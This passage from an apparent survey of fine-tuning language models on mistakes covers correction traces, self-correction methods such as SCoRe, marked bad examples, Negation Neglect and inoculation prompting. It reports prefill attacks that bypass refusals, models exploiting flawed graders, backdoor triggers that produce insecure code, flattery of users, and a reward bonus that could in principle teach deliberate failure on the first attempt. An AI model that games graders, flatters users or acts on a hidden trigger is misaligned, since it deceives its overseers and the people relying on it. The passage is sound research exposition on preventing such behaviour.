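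This does not necessarily conflict with Razin and colleagues' finding that similar pairs do the most harm, even though a plausible mistake closely resembles a correct solution. Their score measures similarity in the model's internal representations and had little relation to how many words two answers share. Two polished solutions that rely on different theorems may be less similar by that measure than two refusals.

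Rejected answers must also be labeled correctly. When Di and colleagues dropped the requirement that the generated solutions be wrong, some correct ones could be used as rejected examples. Training the original 7-billion-parameter model on these pairs lowered its average score on the mathematics benchmarks from 33.3% to 27.0%, while training on pairs whose rejected answers were reliably wrong raised it to 34.5%.

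## Training on mistakes followed by corrections, from 2023

Di and colleagues used plausible mistakes as rejected answers, which training makes less likely. A developer can also leave the mistake in the training text and follow it with a correction, as in the earlier trace for 17 + 25. The developer can then apply the SFT loss to all or part of the trace.

Correction traces can serve two aims. The model may make fewer mistakes on its first try, or it may get better at repairing a mistake it has already made. Asking for two attempts at each problem separates the two. If $a_1$ and $a_2$ are the shares of problems that the model gets right on the first and second attempts, then

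$$a_2 = a_1 + r - b$$

where $r$ is the share it repairs (wrong, then right) and $b$ is the share it breaks (right, then wrong). Any of the three terms can raise the final score, but only $r$ measures repair.

### LEMA puts the mistake in the prompt

Shengnan An and colleagues pursued the first aim in 2023 with LEMA, short for "learning from mistakes". They collected wrong solutions to mathematics problems from several language models. For each one, GPT-4 pointed out the faulty step, explained the error and wrote a corrected solution. An and colleagues then trained smaller models on the corrections that reached the right answer, alongside ordinary worked solutions.

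The wrong solution is part of the prompt, which is masked during training, so the loss covers only GPT-4's text. In testing, the model sees only the problem and answers once, so training on corrections is meant to improve its first attempts. On GSM8K, a set of school word problems, the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 scored roughly 83%, about two points higher than with training on worked solutions alone. Every correction also contains a good solution by GPT-4, so a gain of this size doesn't by itself show that including the mistakes helped.

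### Planting mistakes in synthetic problems

Ye, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, ran a more controlled test. They pretrained models from scratch on program-generated word problems, with arithmetic simple enough that the only difficulty is the order of the steps. The most common mistake is to start computing a quantity before the quantities it depends on are known. Because a program also writes the solutions, it can insert this mistake and then correct it without error.

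Suppose a shop has 5 red bags and 3 more blue bags than red, and the question asks for the total. A solution with a planted mistake would read "Define total as", then a marker that means "go back", then "Define red as 5. Define blue as 5 + 3 = 8. Define total as 5 + 8 = 13." The program inserts a false start like this before each sentence with probability $p$, and may insert several in a row.

All models trained on the same number of tokens. Solutions with mistakes are longer, so the models given those solutions trained on fewer problems. The table gives average accuracy over all test sets, many of which have problems that need more steps than any training problem.

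| Probability of a false start | Mistakes included in the loss | Mistakes masked |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (no mistakes) | 91.8% | |
| 0.05 | 93.3% | 93.1% |
| 0.1 | 94.9% | 94.8% |
| 0.2 | 96.2% | 96.3% |
| 0.5 | 97.5% | 97.7% |

The gains were largest on hard problems. On one set of 23-step problems, accuracy rose from 78.3% after training without mistakes to 88.3% at $p = 0.2$ and 94.5% at $p = 0.5$. At $p = 0.2$, the models went back fewer than 0.3 times per problem, even on hard ones. Repairs at that rate could explain the ten-point gain, but the experiment doesn't rule out that the models also made fewer mistakes to begin with.

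Real solutions don't come with a program that can identify every valid step, so Ye and colleagues also tried a simpler method, which takes a quantity from a later sentence of the same solution and presents it as a false start. At $p = 0.1$ this worked as well as the perfect data, averaging 95.5%. At $p = 0.5$ the average fell to 74.6%, far below the model trained without mistakes. Some of the later quantities could already have been computed at that point, so the method marks some valid steps as mistakes, which probably does more harm as the rate rises.

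### When masking the mistake matters

Without masking, the trace about 17 + 25 trains the model to write "32", object to it and then write "42". Masking removes only the training to write "32". The model still reads "32" and learns to object to it and write "42", so the masked trace still differs from a plain correct example.

The table shows almost no difference between the two versions because of how the program plants mistakes. Suppose two quantities can validly come next and eight can't. At $p = 0.5$, each valid quantity has a probability of 0.25 and each invalid one 0.0625, so a model that favours its most probable tokens starts correctly even though half of its training steps began badly. At $p = 0.2$, a 20-sentence training solution contains five false starts on average, many times more than the trained models wrote. If the models had sampled directly from their probabilities, they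 should have reproduced the false starts at the training rate.

Real mistakes are less evenly spread. Nearly everyone who forgets to carry in 17 + 25 writes 32. If half of the traces for this sum start with "32", a model trained without masking learns to give that token a probability of 0.5, so masking becomes important.

Real mistakes must be found before they can be masked. In *ADASWITCH* (Sun, Wu and colleagues, 2024), a small model worked through its training problems step by step. A rule marked a mathematical step as wrong if its result appeared nowhere in the correct solutions, and a larger model then rewrote that step. If the final answer was right, the whole record became training data, with the marked steps masked. In a manual check of 100 questions, the rule caught only 61% of wrong steps. The model was trained on the rest as if they were correct, unless they led to a wrong final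 answer, which excluded the record.

### Adding the skill after pretraining

Developers usually want to add correction to a finished model by fine-tuning it. To simulate this, Ye and colleagues took a model pretrained without mistakes and trained it further on data with $p = 0.2$. They mostly used LoRA, a common method that needs relatively little compute because it freezes the model's weights and trains small matrices added to them. The rank of these matrices limits how much they can change the model.

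| Training on data with corrections | Mistakes included in the loss | Mistakes masked |
|---|---|---|
| None | 91.8% | |
| LoRA, rank 4 | 85.2% | 90.5% |
| LoRA, rank 32 | 90.5% | 92.3% |
| LoRA, rank 128 | 92.1% | 92.9% |
| All weights, as many tokens as in pretraining | 96.9% | 96.9% |
| In pretraining from the start | 96.2% | 96.3% |

LoRA improved the model only slightly at best and made it worse at low ranks. Masking helped with LoRA, by more than five points at rank 4. The model had never seen mistakes before fine-tuning, so without masking, part of the limited capacity of LoRA's small matrices probably went into learning to write them. Training all the weights taught the model to correct mistakes, but only with as much text as the original pretraining, and it worked no better than pretraining for twice as long on data with corrections.

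The same models easily learned to detect mistakes. With a tiny number of extra weights, a model pretrained without mistakes could tell with 99% accuracy whether a quantity was ready to compute. When Ye and colleagues had the model rewrite any sentence this detector flagged, accuracy on one set of the hardest problems rose only from 78% to 80%. The 99% figure covers all quantities, and a similar test on the model's own first mistakes found the error only about 60% of the time. Rewriting also helps only if the model happens to produce a better sentence.

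Ye and colleagues suggest that repair is harder because the model has to revise its internal computation to find another route, but they did not examine those computations. They advise developers to include corrections in pretraining rather than leave them to fine-tuning. They tested only one kind of mistake, in models not previously trained on any corrections.

### Fine-tuning a model on its own corrections

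Commercial models were trained on text containing many corrections, so fine-tuning might work better on them. Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024), in *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, tested this with Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash. After the model answered a competition mathematics problem, a second prompt said that its solution might contain an error and instructed it to correct any error. The prompt didn't indicate whether the first answer was right.

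They built training data from the model's own output in two ways. STaR keeps the examples where the model's second attempt fixed its first. Pair-SFT pairs a wrong answer with a separate correct answer to the same problem. They also made a version of each dataset with added pairs where both answers are correct, to teach the model to leave good answers alone. The table gives results on 500 test problems and includes SCoRe, their reinforcement learning method.

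| Training | First attempt right | Second attempt right | Repaired | Broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.6% | 41.4% | 4.6% | 15.8% |
| STaR | 55.4% | 41.2% | 5.4% | 19.6% |
| STaR, correct pairs added | 53.6% | 54.0% | 2.6% | 2.2% |
| Pair-SFT | 52.4% | 54.2% | 5.4% | 3.6% |
| Pair-SFT, correct pairs added | 55.0% | 55.0% | 0% | 0% |
| SCoRe | 60.0% | 64.4% | 5.8% | 1.4% |

Before training, asking the model for a second attempt lowered its accuracy, because it made more than three times as many answers wrong as it corrected. Plain Pair-SFT mostly fixed that problem, but its net gain of 1.8 points comes from correcting 27 answers and making 18 wrong, a difference that could easily be due to chance. With correct pairs added, it scored 55.0% on both attempts and corrected no wrong answers.

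Kumar and colleagues found two causes. One is that the fine-tuned models hardly changed their first answers, and many second attempts were identical to the first, like the unchanged drafts from the edit models described earlier. This is a sensible policy for a model that can't tell whether its answer is right, since more than half of the first answers are correct and changing them could make them wrong.

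The other cause is that fine-tuning changes the mistakes the model makes on its first attempts, while the training data contain the original model's mistakes. As Pair-SFT went on, the model got better at repairing a fixed set of first attempts from the original model and worse at repairing its own new ones. Tests on code with the older Gemini 1.0 Pro had a similar result. Pair-SFT raised the share of another model's faulty programs that Gemini could fix from 47.3% to 59.8%, nearly as much as SCoRe did. But when Gemini revised its own programs for the HumanEval benchmark, its second attempts were correct less often than its first, at 54.3% against 56.1%.

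### What reinforcement learning changed

Reinforcement learning samples new attempts throughout training, so the model always trains on its current mistakes. This deals with the shift, but Kumar and colleagues found that ordinary reinforcement learning on the second attempt still produced models that rarely changed their answers. Both attempts improved together. A model that gives its best answer and then repeats it gets as much reward on the training problems as one that learns to correct its mistakes.

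SCoRe therefore trains in two stages. The first rewards only the second attempt, while a strong KL penalty keeps first attempts close to those of the original model. The model can then raise its reward only by changing its answers. The second stage rewards both attempts and adds a bonus of $\alpha$ times the improvement between them. With $\alpha = 2$, the rewards are:

| First attempt | Second attempt | Reward without bonus | Reward with bonus |
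|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 2 | 2 |
| Wrong | Right | 1 | 3 |
| Right | Wrong | 1 | −1 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 0 | 0 |

For any $\alpha$ above 1, a wrong answer followed by a right one earns a higher reward than two right answers, so in principle the model could learn to get its first attempt wrong on purpose. It showed no sign of doing so in mathematics, where first attempts were right 60.0% of the time both with and without the bonus.

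SCoRe's second attempts beat the original model's by 23 points. Better first attempts account for 7.4 of those points, and 14.4 come from changing fewer correct answers to wrong ones. Only 1.2 come from correcting more wrong answers, although the model had fewer left to correct. A model trained with ordinary reinforcement learning to answer once scored 61.8%, which is 2.6 points below SCoRe's second attempts. Corrections played a much larger part on HumanEval. First attempts were slightly worse than before training, at 52.4%, but on the second attempt the model corrected its answers to 15.2% of problems, changed correct answers to wrong ones on 3.0%, and finished at 64.6%.

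Correcting a solution also has to improve accuracy more than solving the problem again from the start. When Kumar and colleagues had a model write 32 solutions per mathematics problem and took the most common answer, accuracy rose by 7.4 points. With 16 solutions and one correction of each, it rose by 10.5 points.

### Fine-tuning models that already reflect

By 2025 many models wrote long chains of reasoning in which they stopped to reconsider. In *Double-Checker*, Xu, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested whether such models could also judge a finished solution. They prompted two models trained on the output of DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, to critique their own answers. The 7-billion-parameter model never produced an informative critique, and the 32-billion-parameter model produced one 8.5% of the time.

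To create the training data, stronger models solved problems, critiqued each solution knowing whether its answer was right, and rewrote the wrong solutions. Only rewrites that reached the right answer were kept. Xu and colleagues trained all the weights on just 1,730 examples, some of which were ordinary solutions. As in LEMA, the earlier attempt is part of the prompt and is not counted in the loss. In use, the model solves a problem, critiques a summary of its own solution and tries again until it judges the answer correct or reaches a limit. The limit was three extra rounds for the smaller model and one for the larger.

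| Training | 7-billion model, average of five benchmarks | 32-billion model, average of five benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 51.1% | 64.3% |
| Plain SFT on the same problems | 53.9% | 71.6% |
| Double-Checker | 61.9% | 75.4% |

The smaller model improved mainly by correcting its answers, while the larger model improved mainly on its first tries. On the 2024 AIME, the smaller model's first tries scored 57.3%, about the same as before training, and further rounds raised its score to 66.5%. The larger model's first tries rose from 72.1% to 77.7%, and one round of correction added only two points. With the extra rounds, the smaller model used about 24,900 tokens per AIME problem, compared with 13,500 for its first try alone.

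Half of the smaller model's lead over plain SFT comes from GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options each. The model scored 20.7% on GPQA before training and 24.2% after plain SFT, no better than guessing. Scores that low suggest that many answers were cut off or badly formatted, which further rounds would help with even if the critiques were poor. On the other four benchmarks, the average lead over plain SFT was 4.9 points.

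Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Need Inherent Reasoning Before Reinforcement Learning?*, studied models that could correct mistakes in English but did much worse in Korean. Their training texts, written by GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, contain self-corrections and start in English, shift to a mix of the two languages, and end in Korean. One method trained only 100 neurons (single units of the network) in the early layers that matter most for processing Korean. The last column of the table gives the share of other people's wrong solutions that the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 corrected.

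| Training | GSM8K in Korean | MATH in Korean (competition problems) | Wrong solutions repaired, in Korean |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5% | 31.2% | 34.7% |
| LoRA | 69.1% | 40.4% | 35.1% |
| Continued pretraining | 74.5% | 44.9% | 41.0% |
| 100 neurons for Korean | 74.9% | 47.3% | 43.2% |

LoRA raised first-attempt accuracy by about ten points but hardly changed repair, which matches Ye and colleagues' result. Training 100 neurons worked best even though it changes far fewer weights than LoRA does, so the amount of change can't be the whole explanation. These models already repaired 67.8% of the solutions in English, and training the neurons probably helped them use that ability in Korean.

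Kim and colleagues tested each model on 100 problems per dataset that it had first got wrong. The Llama model trained with reinforcement learning alone corrected itself on 4% of the GSM8K problems and 6% of the MATH problems, compared with 60% and 71% when neuron training came first. Reinforcement learning raised overall accuracy much less, by 4.3 points on GSM8K and 2.7 on MATH, so the ability to correct a mistake when shown one did not fully carry over to solving new problems.

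Fine-tuning can also teach a model to correct itself more often without making its corrections more effective. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) pushed models toward an unrelated topic by adding a fixed direction to their internal activations. They used LoRA to train the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 on synthetic answers that begin off topic, stop with words such as "Wait, that's not right" and then answer properly, with the loss computed only on the correction. With more of this data, the steered model restarted its answer more often, but the share of restarts that improved the answer stayed about the same.

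The disturbance may have set that limit, because it continued while the model tried to recover and was never part of the training. In a separate test, McKenzie and colleagues gave off-topic openings to an undisturbed 70-billion-parameter Llama model. The model started again in 7% to 13.5% of cases, and about 95% of those new attempts succeeded, compared with about half under disturbance. McKenzie and colleagues describe their result as a test of a single recipe, so other training may or may not do better.

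Fine-tuning on corrections seems to add most when the model can already do the repair and mainly needs to learn when to attempt it. Ye and colleagues' models lacked the ability and gained it only through training on the scale of pretraining. Gemini could often write a correct solution but could not reliably tell when it needed to. Sun and colleagues' results show how much that judgment matters. In a check of 100 records, their small model flagged 52% of wrong steps but also 18% of right ones. If one step in five is wrong, it will flag about 10 wrong steps and 14 right ones in every 100, so a model that rewrote every flagged step would risk breaking more steps than it could fix. Including correct answers left unchanged in the training data guards against this, but if they make up too much of the data, the model stops correcting altogether.

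### Refusals after a bad start

Recovery is easier to teach when the right continuation is short and familiar. Safety-trained models usually refuse a harmful request in their first few words. If an attacker bypasses those words, for example by supplying the opening of a compliant answer, the model often continues that answer. In 2024 Xiangyu Qi and colleagues found that safety training had mainly changed the first few tokens of a model's response.

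They fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model on texts that contain a harmful request, the start of a harmful answer and then a refusal. The loss covered the refusal but not the harmful opening. They used only 256 such examples, and mixed in ordinary requests with helpful answers so that the model would not refuse everything. When an attacker supplied the first ten tokens of the answer, the attack's success rate fell from about 50% to about 3%. Attacks that search for a disruptive string of characters to add to the request still worked, but about half as often on one test set.

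The model already knew how to refuse, so the examples only had to teach it that it could still do so after a harmful opening. The harm is also visible in the text, whereas a wrong step in a proof may look like any other step.

In 2024, Yiming Zhang and colleagues trained models to write a reset marker after unsafe text. The software then discards that text and the model starts its answer again. This cut an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model's rate of unsafe answers from 6.1% to 1.5%. In 2025, ShengYun Peng and colleagues used reinforcement learning in a method named RECAP, which starts a reasoning model's chain of thought with flawed reasoning and rewards the model for reaching a good answer anyway. The planted reasoning argues for complying with harmful requests and refusing harmless ones, so the model also has to learn to recover from too much caution.

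## Keeping bad examples in the data and marking them, from 2024

A correction trace shows that an answer is wrong by correcting it. Many wrong answers come without a correction, and developers usually delete them before SFT. Some researchers keep them, which looks risky because SFT trains the model on "17 + 25 = 32" in the same way as on "17 + 25 = 42". What the model learns from a bad answer therefore depends on the text around it. There are four ways to include "17 + 25 = 32" in the training data.

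| Treatment | What the training text contains | What the developer hopes for |
|---|---|---|
| Unmarked | The question and the work that leads to 32 | The model learns from the sound parts of the work |
| Tagged | A label such as "incorrect" before the work | The model repeats the error only after that label |
| Described as false | The claim that the sum is 32, with a warning that it is wrong | The model learns that the claim is false |
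| Requested | An instruction to add without carrying, then 32 | The model makes the error only on request |

### Wrong reasoning chains without a mark

Tian, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Mistakes*, tried the first treatment on chains of reasoning. They had an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model solve mathematics problems and answer questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects. They sorted the model's chains by whether the final answer matched the reference and dropped any longer than 8,192 tokens. This left about 7,200 mathematics chains and 17,400 MMLU chains, with half of each set wrong. They trained five models with 3 to 32 billion parameters on the right chains, the wrong chains or both.

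The table shows average accuracy for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 after training on the mathematics chains. The last row uses GLOW, a weighting method described below.

| Training chains | Mathematics | General knowledge and reasoning | Planning and medicine |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.0% | 44.5% | 43.0% |
| Right final answers | 53.5% | 51.4% | 51.0% |
| Wrong final answers | 53.5% | 66.2% | 55.4% |
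| Both | 52.7% | 65.6% | 55.2% |
| Both, with GLOW | 55.2% | 67.3% | 55.9% |

The two kinds of chain worked equally well in mathematics, but on the general tests the wrong chains scored 12 points higher, averaged over the five models. When the models were trained on MMLU and tested on mathematics, the advantage of the wrong chains averaged only 2 points, and there was none for the two largest models.

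Many of the chains marked wrong may contain sound reasoning. Tian and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro sort the errors into types, and it put 71% of the wrong mathematics chains under "Evaluation System". The name suggests a fault in the grading, such as a correct answer written in a form that didn't match the reference. If so, most of the wrong mathematics chains were sound, and it is unsurprising that they worked well in mathematics.

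Answer format may also explain part of the gain on the general tests. Before training, Llama 3.1 8B scored 66.5% on MMLU and 0.5% on MMLU-Pro, a harder version with up to ten options per question. A score that far below guessing means the model was not giving its answers in a form the grader could read. Training on the correct mathematics chains lowered its MMLU score to 42.0%, while training on the incorrect ones lowered it only to 62.1%. The incorrect chains may have done less damage to the way the model answers multiple-choice questions.

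Tian and colleagues attribute the gain to mistakes being more varied than correct solutions. They argue that a model trained on mistakes therefore can't rely on one template and overfits more slowly. In support, they report that the loss on correct solutions dropped abruptly at the start of each new pass through the data, as happens when a model memorises examples, while the loss on wrong solutions fell smoothly.

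The second measurement is entropy, which is zero when the model is certain of the next token and grows as it spreads probability over more tokens. While reasoning in its own answers, the model trained on wrong chains had 34% higher entropy on mathematics and 37% higher on other subjects than the model trained on right chains. The paper's abstract gives the average, 35.67%. The model trained on wrong chains also wrote "maybe", "wait" and "but" more often and used fewer digits. Both measurements are consistent with the explanation, but neither establishes that slower fitting or higher entropy causes the better transfer.

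### GLOW weights examples by their progress

GLOW, short for gain-based loss weighting, keeps all the chains and never checks which are wrong. After each epoch it computes $\Delta$, the amount by which an example's loss has fallen since the epoch before, and gives the example the weight

$$w = \alpha\,\bigl(1 - \sigma(\beta \Delta)\bigr)$$

where $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function. With $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 12$, an example whose loss fell by 0.1 gets a weight of 0.23, an example with no change gets 0.5, and one whose loss rose by 0.1 gets 0.77. Training therefore concentrates on examples that have stopped improving, which early in training are mostly the wrong chains. The weight can't distinguish a hard but useful example from one that is pure noise, since the loss may stall on both.

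On the general tests, GLOW beat training on right chains alone by 15.8 points for the 7-billion-parameter model. Adding the wrong chains accounted for 14.2 of those points, and the weighting for only 1.6. Tian and colleagues also continued training with reinforcement learning on school word problems. The model that started from GLOW reached 76.5% on MMLU, compared with 72.8% for the one that started from plain SFT on both kinds of chain.

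### A label before right and wrong reasoning

Two methods from 2024 mark incorrect chains in the training data. *Can LLMs Learn from Previous Mistakes?* (Tong, Li and colleagues, 2024) proposed mistake tuning, which puts the words "correct rationale" or "incorrect rationale" in front of each chain and otherwise uses the ordinary loss. The correct chains were reference solutions, and the incorrect ones were errors made by PaLM 2, a Google model. This is conditional fine-tuning with a two-valued label, so the Bayes derivation given for reward labels also applies.

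They compared it with SFT on the correct chains alone, using two sizes of Flan-T5, an older Google model.

| Model | Training | GSM8K | MathQA | AQuA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 780 million parameters | Correct chains only | 14.3% | 42.8% | 13.1% |
| 780 million parameters | Mistake tuning | 18.4% | 49.0% | 18.1% |
| 3 billion parameters | Correct chains only | 23.8% | 47.2% | 17.8% |
| 3 billion parameters | Mistake tuning | 24.3% | 52.2% | 21.0% |

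AQuA questions have five options, so three of the four AQuA scores are below random guessing and the fourth is barely above it. The gains on MathQA are more convincing, but mistake tuning gives the model extra chains as well as labels. Tian and colleagues got gains from extra wrong chains without labels, so this comparison doesn't show how much the labels contribute.

Renxi Wang and colleagues' negative-aware training, from 2024, was designed for agents, which are models that work through a task in several steps. The label on each training example is an instruction to produce a correct or an incorrect solution. When using the trained model, the developer always asks for a correct one. The method is similar to inoculation prompting, which a year later also used requests for bad behaviour in training, but without good examples for contrast.

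### Warnings that a claim is false

Labels like these are short and appear in a fixed place, whereas *Negation Neglect* (2026) tested warnings in ordinary prose. Its experiments fine-tuned models on documents that described invented events, such as the singer Ed Sheeran winning an Olympic sprint, and repeatedly stated that the events had not happened. On average, the models answered questions as if the claims were true 2.5% of the time before training and 88.6% after. Training on documents without warnings raised the figure to 92.4%, so the warnings prevented very little of the false belief.

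When the same documents were in the prompt, the models interpreted the warnings correctly and identified the claims as false. Putting a warning immediately before and after every sentence about the claim did not solve the problem either. The problem largely disappeared only when the denial was part of the claim itself, as in "Ed Sheeran did not win".

The loss may explain why the position of the denial matters. When the denial is a separate sentence, the document still contains the sentence "Ed Sheeran won", and training makes that sentence more probable. Training makes "did not" more probable instead when the denial is inside the sentence.

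The experiments also showed that models trained on conversations in which an assistant acted maliciously could adopt that behaviour, even when text marked the conversations as examples of bad conduct. A developer who adds condemned examples to the training data may therefore be teaching the model to imitate them.

### Asking for the fault during training

In October 2025, two groups working independently found that explicitly asking for the bad behaviour has nearly the opposite effect. Both called the method inoculation prompting, a name that Daniel Tan, a member of one group, suggested. The developer adds a request to the training prompts for the fault that the answers contain, runs ordinary SFT on the unchanged answers, and leaves the request out when the model is in use.

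Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) demonstrate this most clearly in *Inoculation Prompting*. They rewrote solutions to school mathematics problems in Spanish and in capital letters. A model trained on these solutions answered unrelated questions in capitalised Spanish. They then trained GPT-4.1 with "You always speak in Spanish" in the system prompt, the instructions a developer places before the user's message. This model answered in English and still often used capitals. A model trained with a prompt about capitals instead answered in ordinary Spanish. The training data contained no examples of either combination.

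The result depended on the wording of the system prompt used in the test. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 trained with the Spanish prompt gave 35% of its answers in capitalised English when the system prompt described a helpful assistant, and 75% when the prompt also asked for concise answers.

Tan and colleagues then studied emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on a narrow fault, such as writing insecure code, starts to behave badly in general, for example by expressing hostility to humans. They produced it with three datasets: insecure code, answers that exploit flaws in how a task is graded, and merely odd tastes, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos. Training with the prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant" greatly reduced the general misbehaviour in all three. The models trained on insecure code still wrote it when the prompt was removed, because the prompt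 had described malice rather than insecure code.

A related test involved a backdoor, a hidden trigger that switches on bad behaviour. Half of the 12,000 training examples contained a trigger phrase and insecure code, and the other half contained secure code. One inoculation prompt mentioned evil behaviour "only when an unusual token" appears. It prevented most of the effect, although it identified neither the trigger nor the affected examples. Prompts that didn't mention any trigger were much less effective.

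In *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), the other group, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues, tested in four settings whether a model could still learn a useful skill from flawed data.

| Model | Training data | Training-time request | Result without the request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2 7B | Programs that only pass the one test shown | Write code that fails on other inputs | Two of four requests gave better results than before training |
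| Llama 3 8B | Restaurant reviews in which any mention of ambiance goes with a high score | Score reviews about ambiance higher | The best request recovered most of the accuracy lost to the false pattern |
| Gemma 2B | Arithmetic in which the user is always right and gets praise | Act as if the user is right | Most requests reduced agreement with wrong answers, usually with a small loss in arithmetic |
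| Qwen2 7B | Persuasive but abusive replies from Reddit | Write a mean reply | Four of five requests reduced harassment |

Small changes in wording mattered here too. In the arithmetic setting, "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked, but the same sentence with "Respond" in place of "Behave" worked far less well. In early experiments on the code and Reddit data, Wichers and colleagues also found signs that more training steps reduced the protection, perhaps because the instruction's effect on the model gradually changes.

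### Why a request can reduce learning

Both groups propose that requesting the bad behaviour makes it less surprising to the model, so training changes the model less. Suppose that without any prompt the model gives Spanish a probability of 0.01, and capitals a probability of 0.01 once it is writing Spanish. The SFT loss is then $-\log 0.01 = 4.6$ for the choice of language and another 4.6 for capitals. If a prompt requesting Spanish raises its probability to 0.95, the language loss falls to 0.05 before training begins, and almost all of the remaining loss comes from capitals.

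Wichers and colleagues turn the idea into a formula. Let $T$ measure how strongly a trait shows in the model's answers. Then

$$T_{\text{after}} - T_{\text{before}} = k\,\bigl(T_{\text{data}} - T_{\text{request}}\bigr)$$

where $T_{\text{before}}$ and $T_{\text{after}}$ are the levels without the request, $T_{\text{data}}$ is the level in the training answers, and $T_{\text{request}}$ is the level the untrained model shows when someone asks for the trait. The factor $k$ is the share of the learned change that carries over to prompts without the request. Suppose a model scores 20 for flattery on a scale of 100, the data score 80, and $k = 1$. If the request brings the untrained model to 75, training raises its normal flattery only to 25. If the request brings it to 95, normal flattery falls to 5.

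The formula also predicts when the model will fail to learn a useful trait. In one test, the training answers were both playful and empathetic, and the prompts asked for playfulness. Asking for playfulness also made the untrained model more empathetic, so training taught it little empathy. In another test, the answers were brief and playful, and the prompts asked for brevity. The model did not learn to be brief, but it still learned almost all of the playfulness. Across 32 comparisons on GPT-4.1 mini, $k$ was close to 1.

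A developer can choose a prompt before training by checking which one best elicits the fault. The correlation between how strongly a prompt elicited the fault and how well it later protected against it was 0.90 for the restaurant reviews, 0.69 for the Reddit replies, and 0.57 for both the arithmetic and a second code experiment.

Some results don't fit the formula. Inoculation worked on the Qwen2 model in the code setting, where it should have done nothing because the model had not yet learned to follow instructions and none of the requests made it cheat before training. Tan and colleagues found something similar with a model that learned to like owls from lists of numbers written by another model that liked owls. A prompt about loving owls prevented this, and so did one about hating them, but a prompt about loving birds did not. The word "owl" seems to have mattered more than the request.

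Other tests support the explanation. A prompt worded much like a successful one, but with no mention of a fault, gave no protection. Tan and colleagues also found that "You are Alice" worked as an inoculation prompt against German only if they had first taught the model that "Alice" speaks German.

### Why a denied claim gets through

Neither inoculation nor *Negation Neglect* needs contrasting good examples, so contrast can't explain why their results differ so much. The difference more likely comes from how well the added text predicts the bad text. A request for Spanish makes a Spanish answer nearly certain, but a warning that a false story follows doesn't indicate which story. If the model splits its probability equally among 1,000 false stories, the one in the document has a loss of 6.9, and training can reduce that loss only by storing the story's content.

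This explanation is inferred from the loss, and it needs an addition to account for the warned-against behaviours, because a model can often produce malicious replies without learning anything new. A chat model that has just read that a behaviour is bad should be less likely to produce it, so a bad reply after the warning is more surprising and causes a larger update. A request for the behaviour makes the reply less surprising and the update smaller. *Negation Neglect* proposes instead that training is biased toward storing claims as true. On this view, a model can learn a claim together with its denial but tends to lose the denial under further training.

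### From fine-tuning to production training

In 2025 Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic applied inoculation to reinforcement learning. *Inoculation Adapters* (Riché, Tan and colleagues, 2026) cites their result that, in production training, inoculation cut the emergent misalignment caused by exploiting flawed graders by 75% to 90%. The model still exploited the graders, but inoculation reduced the wider misbehaviour that otherwise followed, as with the insecure code.

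In reinforcement learning, unlike in SFT, the model writes its own attempts, so a request to cheat can lead it to try more ways of cheating.

### The behaviour can return

The model may still learn the bad behaviour but show it only in some situations. Tan and colleagues saw this in 2025 in models trained on insecure code that the user had said was for teaching. These models behaved normally under the default prompt, but the sentence "I'm teaching a class on cybersecurity" brought back some of the general misbehaviour. The sentence had no such effect on the original model, so obedience to the prompt can't explain the misbehaviour.

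Wichers and colleagues found that two of their six models had become more willing to misbehave on request. One of them, a Qwen2.5 model trained on cheating code, also complied more often with harmful instructions unrelated to code. They suggest adding examples in which the model refuses such instructions.

Work from 2026 describes this as a general weakness. Riché and colleagues credit Jan Dubiński and colleagues with showing that prompts only superficially related to the inoculation prompt can bring back the behaviour. Riché and colleagues saw the same effect in their own tests with prompts that shared its keywords, copied its structure or even negated it. A developer who writes "You are not a malicious assistant" in a system prompt could therefore trigger the behaviour they meant to prevent. A test that uses only the default prompt would miss this.

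### Inoculation adapters

Riché and colleagues' remedy is to replace the request with a small set of added weights, called an adapter. They train it with LoRA, described earlier, on data that show only the bad trait, then freeze it and attach it to the model. Next they train a second adapter on the real data, which contain both the good and the bad trait. The first adapter already produces the bad trait, so training pushes the second one less toward learning it. The developer then discards the first adapter and keeps the second.

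This removes the need for a prompt that can elicit the fault. In one experiment, the training answers were in French and encrypted with a letter-shifting cipher that the model could not produce on request. The aim was to teach French but not the cipher. As the account based on surprise predicts, inoculation prompting failed to stop the model from learning the cipher. With the adapters, the model learned French but did not reliably learn the cipher. The adapters also suppressed hate speech in a model that refused to write it on request, and flattery in a model with no instruction training.

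The adapter methods need separate data that show the bad trait and an extra training run. Across nine experiments with several model families, the basic adapter suppressed bad traits strongly but kept less of the good trait than inoculation prompting did. It also left far fewer prompts that could bring back the bad trait. A version that learns how strongly to apply the first adapter to each token kept more of the good trait and left slightly more such prompts. A third version, which also adjusts the second adapter, kept about as much of the good trait as plain SFT but left substantially more such prompts. The averages have wide margins of error, and the ranking of methods changed from one experiment to another.

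## Training on critiques, from 2025

Labels and inoculation prompts give the model context for a bad answer, but the loss still trains it to write that answer. Critique fine-tuning instead puts an answer, right or wrong, in the prompt, as LEMA did with wrong solutions, and trains the model to write a critique of it. A stronger model writes the critiques used as training targets. After training, the model receives only a question and answers it without writing a critique.

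Wang, Yue and Chen (2025), in *Critique Fine-Tuning*, introduced the method. With $x$ as the question, $y$ as the answer and $c$ as the critique, the loss is

$$L = -\log p(c \mid x, y)$$

This is the SFT loss with a critique as the demonstration. One training example for the sum 17 + 25 could look like this:

| Part of the training text | Content | In the loss? |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction | Judge whether this solution is correct. | No |
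| Question | What is 17 + 25? | No |
| Answer to judge | 7 + 5 = 12, write down the 2. 1 + 2 = 3. The answer is 32. | No |
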